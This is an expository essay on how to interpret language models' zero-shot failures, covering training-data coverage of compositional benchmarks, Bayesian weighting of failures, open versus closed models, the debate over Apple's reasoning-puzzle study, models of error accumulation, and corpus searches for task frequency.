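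Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, make a similar criticism of compositional benchmarks such as SCAN and COGS. Withholding combinations from the training set no longer ensures that they are new to a pretrained model, because they may have appeared in its pretraining data. They call this combination leakage and argue that the growth of pretraining corpora has made it impossible to ignore.

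Leakage is usually a reason to distrust high scores, but it also affects how to interpret low ones. A model that fails on a withheld combination has failed to generalise if the combination was absent from its pretraining data, but if the combination was common there, the model has failed to learn something it had the chance to learn. The benchmark's own split doesn't show which of these happened.

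Xu and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on unseen combinations. They show a model all 16 examples of a small task and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. The input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a grid of 16 cells in which each letter determines four cells. A program can handle each letter separately or list all 16 cases. The score, from 0 to 100, is higher for programs that handle each letter separately and make few errors.

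OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 when it controlled a square block, 27 when it controlled a column, and less than 1 when it controlled four random cells. The task is equally compositional in all four versions. With this design, testers don't need to know which combinations the model has seen, but pretraining may still explain part of the pattern. Code that builds a grid row by row is probably much more common than code that fills scattered cells, and it is also easier to write. Testers who use this design therefore still have to make assumptions about the data, though different ones.

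### What a usable statement names

A statement about the training data is useful if it describes them in the same terms as the test. It should cover:

- Primitives: which basic operations the data contain, and how many different ones. In the chain of modular additions, these are the 49 single additions modulo 7.
- Difficulty levels: the range of levels in the data, in the same unit as the test, such as chains of one to four additions.
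- Combinations: which ways of joining the primitives occur and which do not, for example whether the number 5 ever appears in a longer chain.
- Surface forms: the notation, wording and answer format of the examples. A line of program code and a word problem about days of the week can require the same addition.
- Rough frequency: how often each of these occurs, at least to within a factor of ten or so.
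- Training stage: whether the examples come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
- Evidence: the grounds for each of the other entries, even if the honest entry is "none".

The number of different primitives in the training data matters because models may learn how to combine one operation from examples of how others combine. In the original SCAN test, networks had seen "jump" only on its own. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, made simple changes to the training data, and standard networks then generalised almost perfectly. Sun and colleagues describe the change as an increase in the number of primitives. Researchers already knew that the composed "jump" commands were missing from the training data, but a statement listing only those commands would have left out the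 feature that Patel and colleagues changed.

For combinations, it is possible to state coverage as a number when the training set is known. Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, built a dataset from kitchen videos in which the training part includes the verb "cut" and the noun "celery" but never the two together. They measured the difference between the training and test parts as

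D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of item k in the training and test parts. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For single verbs and nouns they set α to 0.5 and kept D below 0.02, so the primitives were about equally common in both parts. For verb–noun pairs they set α to 0.1, which makes D depend mostly on whether a pair occurs in training at all, and required D to exceed 0.6.

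These figures describe only the dataset's own training split. Yagcioglu and colleagues also tested pretrained models, including Llama 2, and warned that pretraining may have broken the separation between training and test data. Web text surely includes descriptions of cutting celery, for example. For a model pretrained on such text, a complete statement would give the two values measured on the dataset and, separately, what is assumed about the pretraining data.

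A list of the combinations missing from the training data may still overlook data that support a wrong answer. Jabbar and colleagues compared an easy and a hard task from COGS. The easy task requires a single generalisation, which the training data support well. For the hard task, the training data leave the intended answer ambiguous or even contradict it. They argue that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity without invalidating the test. Whether a failure on the hard task counts against a model therefore depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

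A statement of what the pretraining data are assumed to contain should cover surface forms, because they can affect scores even when the task stays the same. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that details of the logical formulas in COGS that are irrelevant to meaning affected model performance, including on parts of the benchmark that had appeared impossible. Sun and colleagues found that two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when their data came from the same source than when they shared a definition of compositionality. The scoring rule also matters, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as part of a language model's test distribution.

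How often something appears in the pretraining data matters, as well as whether it appears. The extra examples Kim and Linzen added for each withheld word in COGS made a difference. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied the shape of the whole distribution mathematically and in experiments. When rare tasks made up a larger share of pretraining, models were better at identifying the right task under changed conditions but generalised less well, especially with little data. Their models learned from examples in the prompt, so the result may not carry over to zero-shot tests.

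The training stage is easy to overlook. If a developer pretrains a model on web text with few long chains and then uses reinforcement learning on millions of generated ones, a statement about pretraining alone would be accurate but misleading about the released model. Hupkes and colleagues found that the vast majority of studies considered generalisation at only one stage.

The strongest evidence that the training data lack the relevant items comes from building the training set without them. *At the Edge of Understanding* does this in its experiment with typos, which puts one error into each word in a chosen share of the words in the test stories. The model read single letters, so an error could not also change how the text was divided into word fragments. This design makes clear what is new to the model, how new it is, and why one should believe it is new.

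Researchers who lack access to the training data can use a proxy and say so. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP models, which match images with text. On synthetic data that they controlled, accuracy was higher for feature pairings fully seen in training than for those partly or fully unseen. For three existing benchmarks, they estimated familiarity from the overlap with COCO, a public image collection that stood in for part of the training data. Readers can dispute whether COCO is a good proxy, which they couldn't do if the researchers had only called the test pairings new. Searches of open text corpora can provide similar evidence for language models.

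A complete statement for the chain of additions might read as follows (the details are invented). The tester assumes that all 49 single additions are common in the pretraining data, that chains of two to four additions occur thousands of times, mostly in program code, and that chains of eight occur fewer than a hundred times. The model's near-perfect accuracy on single additions supports the assumption that they are common. A search of one public corpus supports the figures for chains, although the model's own corpus may differ. The tester has no evidence about post-training.

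It is best to write this statement before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to assume whatever coverage makes the result most interesting. The tester can work out what a failure would mean under each assumption the evidence leaves open, and claim only what holds under all of them.

### One failure under four assumptions

Suppose a model solves nearly all chains of up to four additions but fails on nearly all chains of eight, and the tester has ruled out faults in the test. The following table shows how the interpretation of this result depends on the training data.

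| Assumption about the training data | What the failure supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of eight are common | The model did not learn the level despite good coverage, which is evidence of a model limit | Whether the architecture or the training method is responsible |
| Chains of up to four are common, but longer ones are absent | The model does not extrapolate from four additions to eight | Whether it would learn chains of eight from examples |
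| Only single additions occur | The model can combine additions it has seen only singly, but this ability gives out somewhere between four and eight | Whether examples of any chains, short or long, would extend it |
| Unknown | This model failed on these chains under these test conditions | All of the above |

If chains of eight additions were common in the pretraining data, the model's answers are evidence of a limit. If the data contained only single additions, the same answers are partly a success, because the model has already shown compositional generalisation on the shorter chains.

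Dziri and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-3 on multiplication fits the row for data that contain only the easy levels. Their zero-shot tests of GPT-4 belong in the "unknown" row, as do the tests of commercial models on automata and puzzles.

A failure in the "unknown" row still has some value as evidence. A tester who can roughly estimate how likely the data are to cover the hard level can calculate how much the failure should count.

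### How much a failure should count

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the model could not learn to solve chains of eight even with plenty of examples, and H2 the hypothesis that it could. Let c be the probability that the training data covered chains of eight well, and assume c is the same under both hypotheses.

Under H1, the model is certain to fail. Under H2, it is also certain to fail if the data did not cover the level. If they did, it has a 5% chance of failing anyway. The probability of failure under H2 is therefore

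P(failure | H2) = (1 − c) · 1 + c · 0.05 = 1 − 0.95c

The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the probabilities of failure under H1 and H2, which is 1 / (1 − 0.95c).

If the tester thinks there is a 90% chance that the data did not cover chains of eight, then c is 0.1, failure has a probability of 0.905 under H2, and the ratio is about 1.1 to 1. A tester who began with even odds between the hypotheses should now give H1 a probability of about 52%, because the failure barely favors H1. If the tester thinks there is only a 10% chance that the data did not cover them, then c is 0.9, failure has a probability of 0.145 under H2, and the ratio is about 6.9 to 1. Starting from even odds, the tester should then give H1 a probability of about 87%.

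A larger test would help much less than better evidence about the data could. Testing more chains of eight can establish more firmly that the model fails at this level, but at best this reduces the 5% to zero. The ratio is then 1 / (1 − c), which is still only 1.1 to 1 when c is 0.1. If the tester instead became certain that the data covered the level, the ratio would rise to 20 to 1 with the 5% unchanged.

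The 5% depends on roughly how often chains of eight appear in the data. If the data contained only a few, a model capable of learning them might still have a 50% chance of failing. With c at 0.9, the ratio would then drop from 6.9 to about 1.8, and the probability of H1 from 87% to about 65%. Possible faults in the test also lower the probability of H1. If there is a 20% chance of a fault that makes any model fail, the probability of H1 falls to about 76%, with the original 5% and c at 0.9.

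The failure should also change the tester's view of the data. A tester who is convinced of H2 and initially put the chance of coverage at 90% should lower it to about 31%, because a gap in the data is now the more likely explanation. The same failure can therefore reasonably make one researcher more confident that the model is limited and another more confident that its training data have a gap.

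Success on chains of eight, by contrast, refutes H1 in this example whatever the data contained, because H1 implies certain failure. In practice, the tester would have to exclude memorised answers and lucky guesses. Success shows that the model can do the task, but not that it generalised, because the data may have contained many similar chains.

### What closed and open models allow one to infer

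How much a tester can find out about c depends on which model they choose. Michaelov and colleagues provide a framework for this choice. They define a closed model, such as ChatGPT in a browser, as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. For an open-weight model, the developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and code that lets users run the model and see the probability of every possible next token.

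They identify three problems with closed models. The versioning problem is that the system may change without notice or disappear. For example, updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 changed their performance at recognising prime numbers by as much as 60%, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. The credit assignment problem is that the language model is only one part of the product, so a hidden prompt, filter, web search or calculator may have influenced the answer. The information restriction problem is that users see only text, but many analyses require probabilities or the model's internal states.

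The framework relates these problems to what a researcher wants to show:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system did something at least once | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how well a model performs | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only if the versioning and credit assignment problems are solved | Sufficient |
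| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal states | Not sufficient | Sometimes, but may also require training data or code |

For closed models, the "only if" condition could be met in principle, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that offers persistent access to exact versions with assurances that nothing has changed. They also see no reliable way at present to separate a closed model from the product around it.

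Open weights are usually not enough to establish the cause of a zero-shot failure from a model's outputs, although the table might suggest otherwise. The weights allow anyone to repeat the test on the same model, but they do not come with a list of what the model trained on. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that questions about the role of training data often require the data themselves, and they name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families with published training data. Their main concern is overlap between training and test data, which can inflate scores. Gaps in coverage can instead lower scores, and finding them also requires knowing what the model trained on.

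The paper ends with a checklist of three questions for authors and reviewers. The first is whether any main result depends on a pretrained model's behaviour generalising beyond the test. If an author claims only that a model behaved a certain way at one time, the answer is no and the other questions do not apply. The second is whether readers can identify the exact system, rely on it to stay the same, and obtain it. Chat or API access generally does not meet this condition. For an open-weight model, the author should give at least a link and a download date.

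The third question is whether there is enough information about the model to support the specific claim. The guidance distinguishes seven kinds of claim. The text of the answers may be enough to support a claim about a benchmark score. A claim that a model is generally capable or incapable of a type of task usually requires output probabilities and may require information about the training data. An author who attributes behaviour to a design feature, such as the architecture, needs enough information to rule out other explanations, including information about the training data.

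Under this checklist, the claim "transformers cannot construct large automata" requires information about training data, but "GPT-5.1 failed on these automata in this test" does not. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject a paper for using closed models without justification. This rule is severe because the strongest models are closed, and it would exclude many of the studies people most want to read. A milder rule would let researchers test closed models but limit their conclusions to what the available information supports.

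### Two objections

People outside the developer often cannot know what a commercial model was trained on, so any statement about its data is often a guess. But anyone who presents a failure as a limit of the model is already guessing, because they implicitly assume that the data covered the hard level. In the constructed example, the choice of assumption makes the difference between 52% and 87%. If the assumption is stated, someone with better information can correct it.

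Partial knowledge of the training data can also help. Hupkes and colleagues compare the situation to experiments with human adults, whose lifelong experience of language no experimenter controls. Psychologists therefore use materials that are almost certainly new to the participants, such as invented words for them to inflect. This assumption is less safe for a language model, because its corpus may include the published experiments. But researchers can sometimes inspect a model's training data, which they can never do with a person's experience.

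If a tester finds no relevant information, the entry should be "unknown" and the conclusion must be weaker. A researcher who needs a stronger conclusion can repeat the test on a model with published training data, or train a small model on data they control. The drawback is that either model may differ from the commercial one that prompted the question.

The other objection is that users care only whether a model fails. This is correct for a company deciding whether to use a model to process invoices, which has no reason to ask whether errors come from the architecture or the data. Hupkes and colleagues accept practical usefulness as a legitimate motive for testing generalisation, and it was by far the most common one in their review. Michaelov and colleagues also accept studying closed models when the question is how deployed systems affect people.

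But a test for users should resemble the intended use, and more than 20% of the practically motivated studies in the review relied on artificially divided or fully generated data. The company may learn little about how a model handles invoices from its failure on synthetic puzzles, just as a researcher may learn little about transformers. The result also applies only to the version tested. If the company wants to know whether the next version will do better, or whether fine-tuning on its own invoices would help, the cause of the failure matters to it too.

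A more radical version of this objection is that the training data of large models are now so extensive that almost everything users ask for resembles something in them, so users hardly ever need a model to generalise in complex ways. Hupkes and colleagues mention this argument as a provocation and do not take a side, but they ask researchers who believe it to say so and explain why. The argument is also an assumption about pretraining coverage, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the assumption that a test item is new.

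## Ruling out faults in the test

A failure is evidence about a model only if the test gave the model a fair chance to succeed. In the earlier calculation, a 20% chance of a faulty test lowered the probability of a model limit from 87% to 76%. Testers can reduce this uncertainty without knowing anything about the training data. A 2025 Apple study is a useful example because critics raised specific objections, which other researchers tested and Apple later answered.

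### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by slides and jumps | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
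| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three pairs, and three people in puzzles with more pairs.

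The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal, even a long one. The prompts were almost zero-shot. They gave the rules and one small solved puzzle to show the answer format.

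On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the point of collapse, although most of their token budget was still unused. This drop was steepest for o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

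The collapses are real drops, but a score of zero on 25 samples isn't enough to tell whether a model never succeeds or only rarely does. A model with a true success rate of 11% would fail all 25 attempts about one time in 20.

### The objections and Apple's replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributed the collapse to the design of the experiments. The model Claude Opus wrote most of this short preprint.

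One objection was that the answers were too long for the token budget. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the full solution for 12 disks but not for 13, so no model could have solved the largest puzzles in the required form. But accuracy had already collapsed at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. The first version of the comment had put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, based on the assumption that models write out the whole list of moves again after every move. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen suggested that they choose to stop early, and cited an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

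In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks and located the first wrong move in each answer. It came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. A model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list, so early stopping can't explain these errors. Length may still have affected the results for 12 disks, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, and writing 4,095 moves twice would take about 82,000 tokens.

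Another objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a three-person boat, but the study had marked models as failing these puzzles. The objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes. They replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The unsolvable puzzles therefore had not caused the collapse.

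Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle, instead of a list of moves. For 15 disks, they wrote correct programs with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This suggests that the models know the method. However, the program is a textbook example that is probably in the training data, and a model can write it without tracking the disks. Shojaee and colleagues gave similar reasons for not allowing tools. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that even ordinary chatbots have. As with multiplication, the answer depends on whether the tester wants to measure the whole system or the model alone.

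A smaller objection was that the instructions did not match the scoring. According to Lawsen, the Blocks World prompt asked for a solution with the fewest moves, which is much harder to find than just any solution, but the simulator accepted all valid solutions. A model that followed the instructions could have wasted effort on a requirement that did not affect its score. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the fewest moves.

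Lawsen meant the comment as a joke. The Decoder reported that Lawsen described it as filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes a post in which Lawsen admits that the "obvious satire" was apparently hard to tell from papers people submit in earnest. Shin (2025) presented it to a journal club as genuine research by Anthropic staff and later published a correction. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) still cites the result about programs as a sign that models understand the puzzle. The joke does not make the objections wrong, but each one must be judged on its own evidence. Anyone can check the mathematics behind the unsolvable puzzles, while the result about programs rests on an unstated number of trials. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* is a reply by a critic who first reproduced some of Apple's results.

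### Solving a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections about length and solvability with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each configuration ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it could not solve, so long answers cannot fully explain the drop in effort that Apple observed.

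They also let two copies of the model take turns. This did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

The River Crossing results changed completely once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can return repeatedly, which takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips without any planning. This routine doesn't work with a three-person boat.

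Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded from the Tower of Hanoi results that models have intrinsic weaknesses beyond the limits on output. But splitting the solution into short answers does not reduce the number of moves the model has to get right. Eight disks still take at least 255 moves, and the model fails if any move is illegal.

### How small errors accumulate

If a model gets each move wrong with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, it completes L moves without an error with probability

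P(success) = (1 − p)^L

In the earlier Tower of Hanoi example, which used this formula, an error rate of 0.1% per move brought success on 12 disks below 2%. At the same rate, a model would still solve eight disks about 77% of the time, yet the models Apple tested collapsed at that size. To solve 12 disks half the time, a model would need an error rate of about 0.017% per move.

Shojaee and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that accumulated errors did not cause the collapse. First, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make wrong moves without randomness, and those errors accumulate in the same way.

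The collapse on short puzzles is stronger evidence. A model that gets 0.1% of moves wrong would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 99% of the time and a 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle 98% of the time. For its success rate to fall to 5%, it would have to get about 24% of River Crossing moves or 12% of Checker Jumping moves wrong. A model that makes errors this often has trouble with individual moves, so its failure can be explained without a long chain of moves.

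The position of the first error is another check on whether the error rate is constant. If every move had the same probability p of error, the first error on a long puzzle would come at about move 1/p on average, regardless of the number of disks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it came at around move 100 with 10 disks, which suggests an error rate near 1%, but before move 50 with 12 disks, which suggests more than 2%. Individual moves apparently become harder as the number of disks grows, so predictions based on the error rate for small puzzles will overestimate success on large ones.

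### Where independence fails

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fits measured accuracy poorly. They propose that the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one, is slightly inaccurate. In a long task with few distinct symbols, similar inaccuracies recur and add up instead of cancelling out. The model chooses a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, this leads to an accuracy of

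a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible wrong alternatives, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares it with independent errors, with both curves set to reach 50% at the same length.

| Length, relative to the 50% point | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
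|---|---:|---:|
| One quarter | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| One half | 71% | 94% |
| Same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 16% |
| Four times | 6% | 4% |

Accuracy stays almost perfect for longer and then falls more abruptly, so one would expect accumulated errors of this kind to cause a sudden collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list the first moves for ten disks. The prompt included a simple rule for finding the disk to move at each step, and random labels on the disks ruled out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed as the list grew, much as in Apple's study, and the decline followed the formula's curve. They take this as evidence that the models fail because small errors accumulate, not because their reasoning fails. The fit is good evidence that the decline is regular, but weaker evidence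 for the proposed cause, because a version of the formula in which errors add up more slowly fitted about as well.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When the prompt prescribed a fixed procedure, the same model's results followed the curve, so Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model had been switching methods between lengths. They also improved multiplication by having a model label each digit with its place value. With these labels, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain prompt, so changing the notation can affect results more than changing the model.

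Pushkin and Abbé found another way in which errors can fail to be independent. They gave models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, each in a separate call that contained only the current position. In Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and spread fairly evenly over the moves. In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few. These hard moves mostly differed between models, so the puzzle alone does not determine which moves are hard.

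This distinction determines whether repeated attempts help. Suppose a solution has 195 moves, as Checker Jumping does with 13 checkers of each colour, and a model makes 1.2 errors per solution on average. If the errors are spread evenly across the moves, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts at each move would correct nearly all of them. If instead the model gets two particular moves wrong 60% of the time and the rest always right, it succeeds 16% of the time. If its wrong answers for each of those moves are also the same, voting makes the result worse, because the majority is wrong on both moves.

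Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, called LEAD, lets a model recover from such errors. When its answers for a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the predictions for the disputed move are put to a vote. The table shows the success rates of OpenAI's o4-mini on Checker Jumping:

| Method | 11 of each colour | 12 | 13 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
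| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

A score of zero under one method therefore did not mean that the model lacked the ability. The notation may cause part of the difficulty. The models usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, for example by leaving out one R in a long row of identical Rs. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers could prevent this, but they did not test it.

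They also gave the models a strategy that identifies a good move directly. Shojaee and colleagues had reported that supplying an algorithm did not help, but their algorithm for Checker Jumping was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it still had to do most of the work of finding the solution, so the result from Shojaee and colleagues is weak evidence that models cannot carry out given steps in that puzzle.

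### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A test fault makes a competent model perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily doubt whether a good score shows competence, but rarely doubt whether a bad score shows a lack of it.

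Some tests make demands unrelated to the ability in question. For example, a tester can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to each. The second method often gives better results because it doesn't require the model to judge grammar explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt format, tokenization, context length and output constraints as other factors that can hide an ability.

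Zero-shot testing can be such a demand. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people received instructions, training and feedback, while language models were tested zero-shot. The people did better on deeply nested sentences, but once the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better. Adding examples is therefore a useful check, provided they come from easy levels, because examples at the tested level could teach the model what the test is meant to measure.

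Two further causes are harder to see from the answers alone. A model may be unable to do enough computation, as when it must answer without written steps, or one process inside it may interfere with another. In small transformers trained on modular addition, researchers found a general procedure for adding alongside memorised answers, which kept test scores low until further training removed them.

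A defender of a model could use this distinction to excuse any failure by blaming some unnamed condition. The explanation is useful only if it names the condition, so that someone can change it and repeat the test. Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as part of the ability they are testing. Shojaee and colleagues count the reliable execution of many steps as part of reasoning, while Lawsen counts it as typing. More experiments will not settle that disagreement, because the two sides are asking about different abilities.

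### Missing skills and failures to combine them

When a model fails a task with several steps, it may lack one of the required skills or be unable to combine them. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by giving the model part of the solution. A stronger model breaks each problem into steps and solves them. If the tested model fails the original problem, it receives a version with the first step solved, then the first two, and so on up to the last step. The smallest number of solved steps it needs is its minimum scaffolding level. For comparison, *STaD* also tests each step separately.

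For example, a problem might ask how much a farmer earns from the eggs left over after breakfast and baking. The model has to add up the eggs used, subtract them from the total and multiply by the price. If it gets the answer wrong when told how many eggs were used, but right when also told how many remain, it fails at the subtraction step. If it can do the same subtraction as a separate problem, the failure comes from combining the steps.

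They applied this to six models with two to eight billion parameters. One group of 61 problems about time required two unit conversions, two duration calculations and an answer in JSON, a structured data format. Qwen2.5 3B solved 46% of these unaided and another 52% with help. Llama 3.2 3B, a model of the same size, solved 10% unaided and another 31% with help. It never solved the remaining 59%.

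An and colleagues conclude that many failures come from combining skills the models have, and that separate tests overestimate what models can do. Their figures do not always support this. Qwen2.5 3B scored 51% on unit conversion, 54% on durations and 55% on JSON output when tested separately. If errors were independent, it should have solved about 4% of the 61 combined problems, but it solved 46%. The separate scores are averages over the whole benchmark, and these problems may be easier than most. The separate questions may also leave out context that the model needs. In either case, the separate scores would have led a tester to underestimate the model.

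The JSON requirement may also be a fault in the test. The six models' accuracy on this formatting step alone ranged from 38% to 70%. Because the method never reveals the last step, a model that can work out the time but not format it would appear unable to solve the problem even with full help.

Giving the model the results of some steps is also more informative when the steps require different skills than when they are all alike, as in the chain of modular additions. If a model fails on eight additions but succeeds once it is given the result of the first four, it has only solved a chain of four, which it could do anyway.

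### Checks in order

The cheapest checks come first, because they can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Run a correct solver on every test item and pass its answers through the scoring program. This catches unsolvable items and scoring errors. It would have caught the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.
2. Calculate how many tokens a correct answer needs, including any copy in the reasoning, and compare this with the budget. Utsho and colleagues' nine-puzzle study, for example, kept its budget fixed as solutions grew longer.
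3. Read a sample of the failures. Count answers that were cut off, abbreviated or in the wrong format separately from wrong answers, and record where the first real error occurs.
4. Make sure that the instructions and the scoring ask for the same thing. Then change the wording, notation and answer format, and add a few easy worked examples. If the score rises sharply, the original test understated the ability.
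5. Test each primitive separately in the same notation, using positions from the hard level as well as the easy ones. If the model often fails here, the problem is not one of combination.
6. Use the measured error rate to predict success on the full task with (1 − p)^L. If the observed score is close to the prediction, accumulated errors are enough to explain the failure. If it is far lower, look for errors that concentrate on particular steps.
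7. Start the model from correct intermediate positions, or give it the results of earlier steps. Take several attempts at each step and see whether the same errors recur.
8. Repeat the test often enough to support the claim, and report the uncertainty. No successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 25%.

A failure that passes all these checks is a real failure of that model at that level, but its cause may still be a gap in the training data. River Crossing with three pairs has a short solution that fits easily within the budget, and the models Apple tested still failed. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, and say that nobody can judge which puzzles are harder for a model without knowing its training data. The checks cannot show whether such examples are scarce, because they cover only the model's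 answers.

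## Estimating what the pretraining data contained

The earlier calculation depended heavily on the probability that the training data covered the hard level. Testers often guess this probability, but they can estimate it. The most direct method is to search the training text. If that text is unpublished, they can look for traces of it in the model's answers.

### Searching a corpus for a task

Researchers can search the training text itself for models with published training data, such as OLMo and Pythia, which was trained on the Pile. For other models, they search a public collection of similar text as a proxy, such as C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, or the Pile.

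The tester then chooses a signature, a string or pattern that marks a passage as an example of the task. For *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) needed signatures for shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". They searched C4 for phrases people use when writing about these ciphers, such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-2" (and its equivalent for every other shift) and "the next letter in the alphabet". They also tried searching for common words in encoded form, but this produced too many false matches. For example, one shift turns "stop" into "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

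Many of the phrases also had other meanings. For example, ROT2 is a gene, and rot-5 can refer to a scheme for encoding numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore checked the matches by hand and discarded the false ones. They also counted each document only once.

They then compared the counts with accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. Those three shifts are also the most common in C4. A shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, since a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 13. (Each prompt contained one encoded example, so this was not strictly a zero-shot test.)

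GPT-4's accuracy on the three common shifts does not match their frequency in C4, where 13 was the most common, because GPT-4 found 13 the hardest of the three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, and a model may also learn more from such texts than from forum posts that merely use a cipher.

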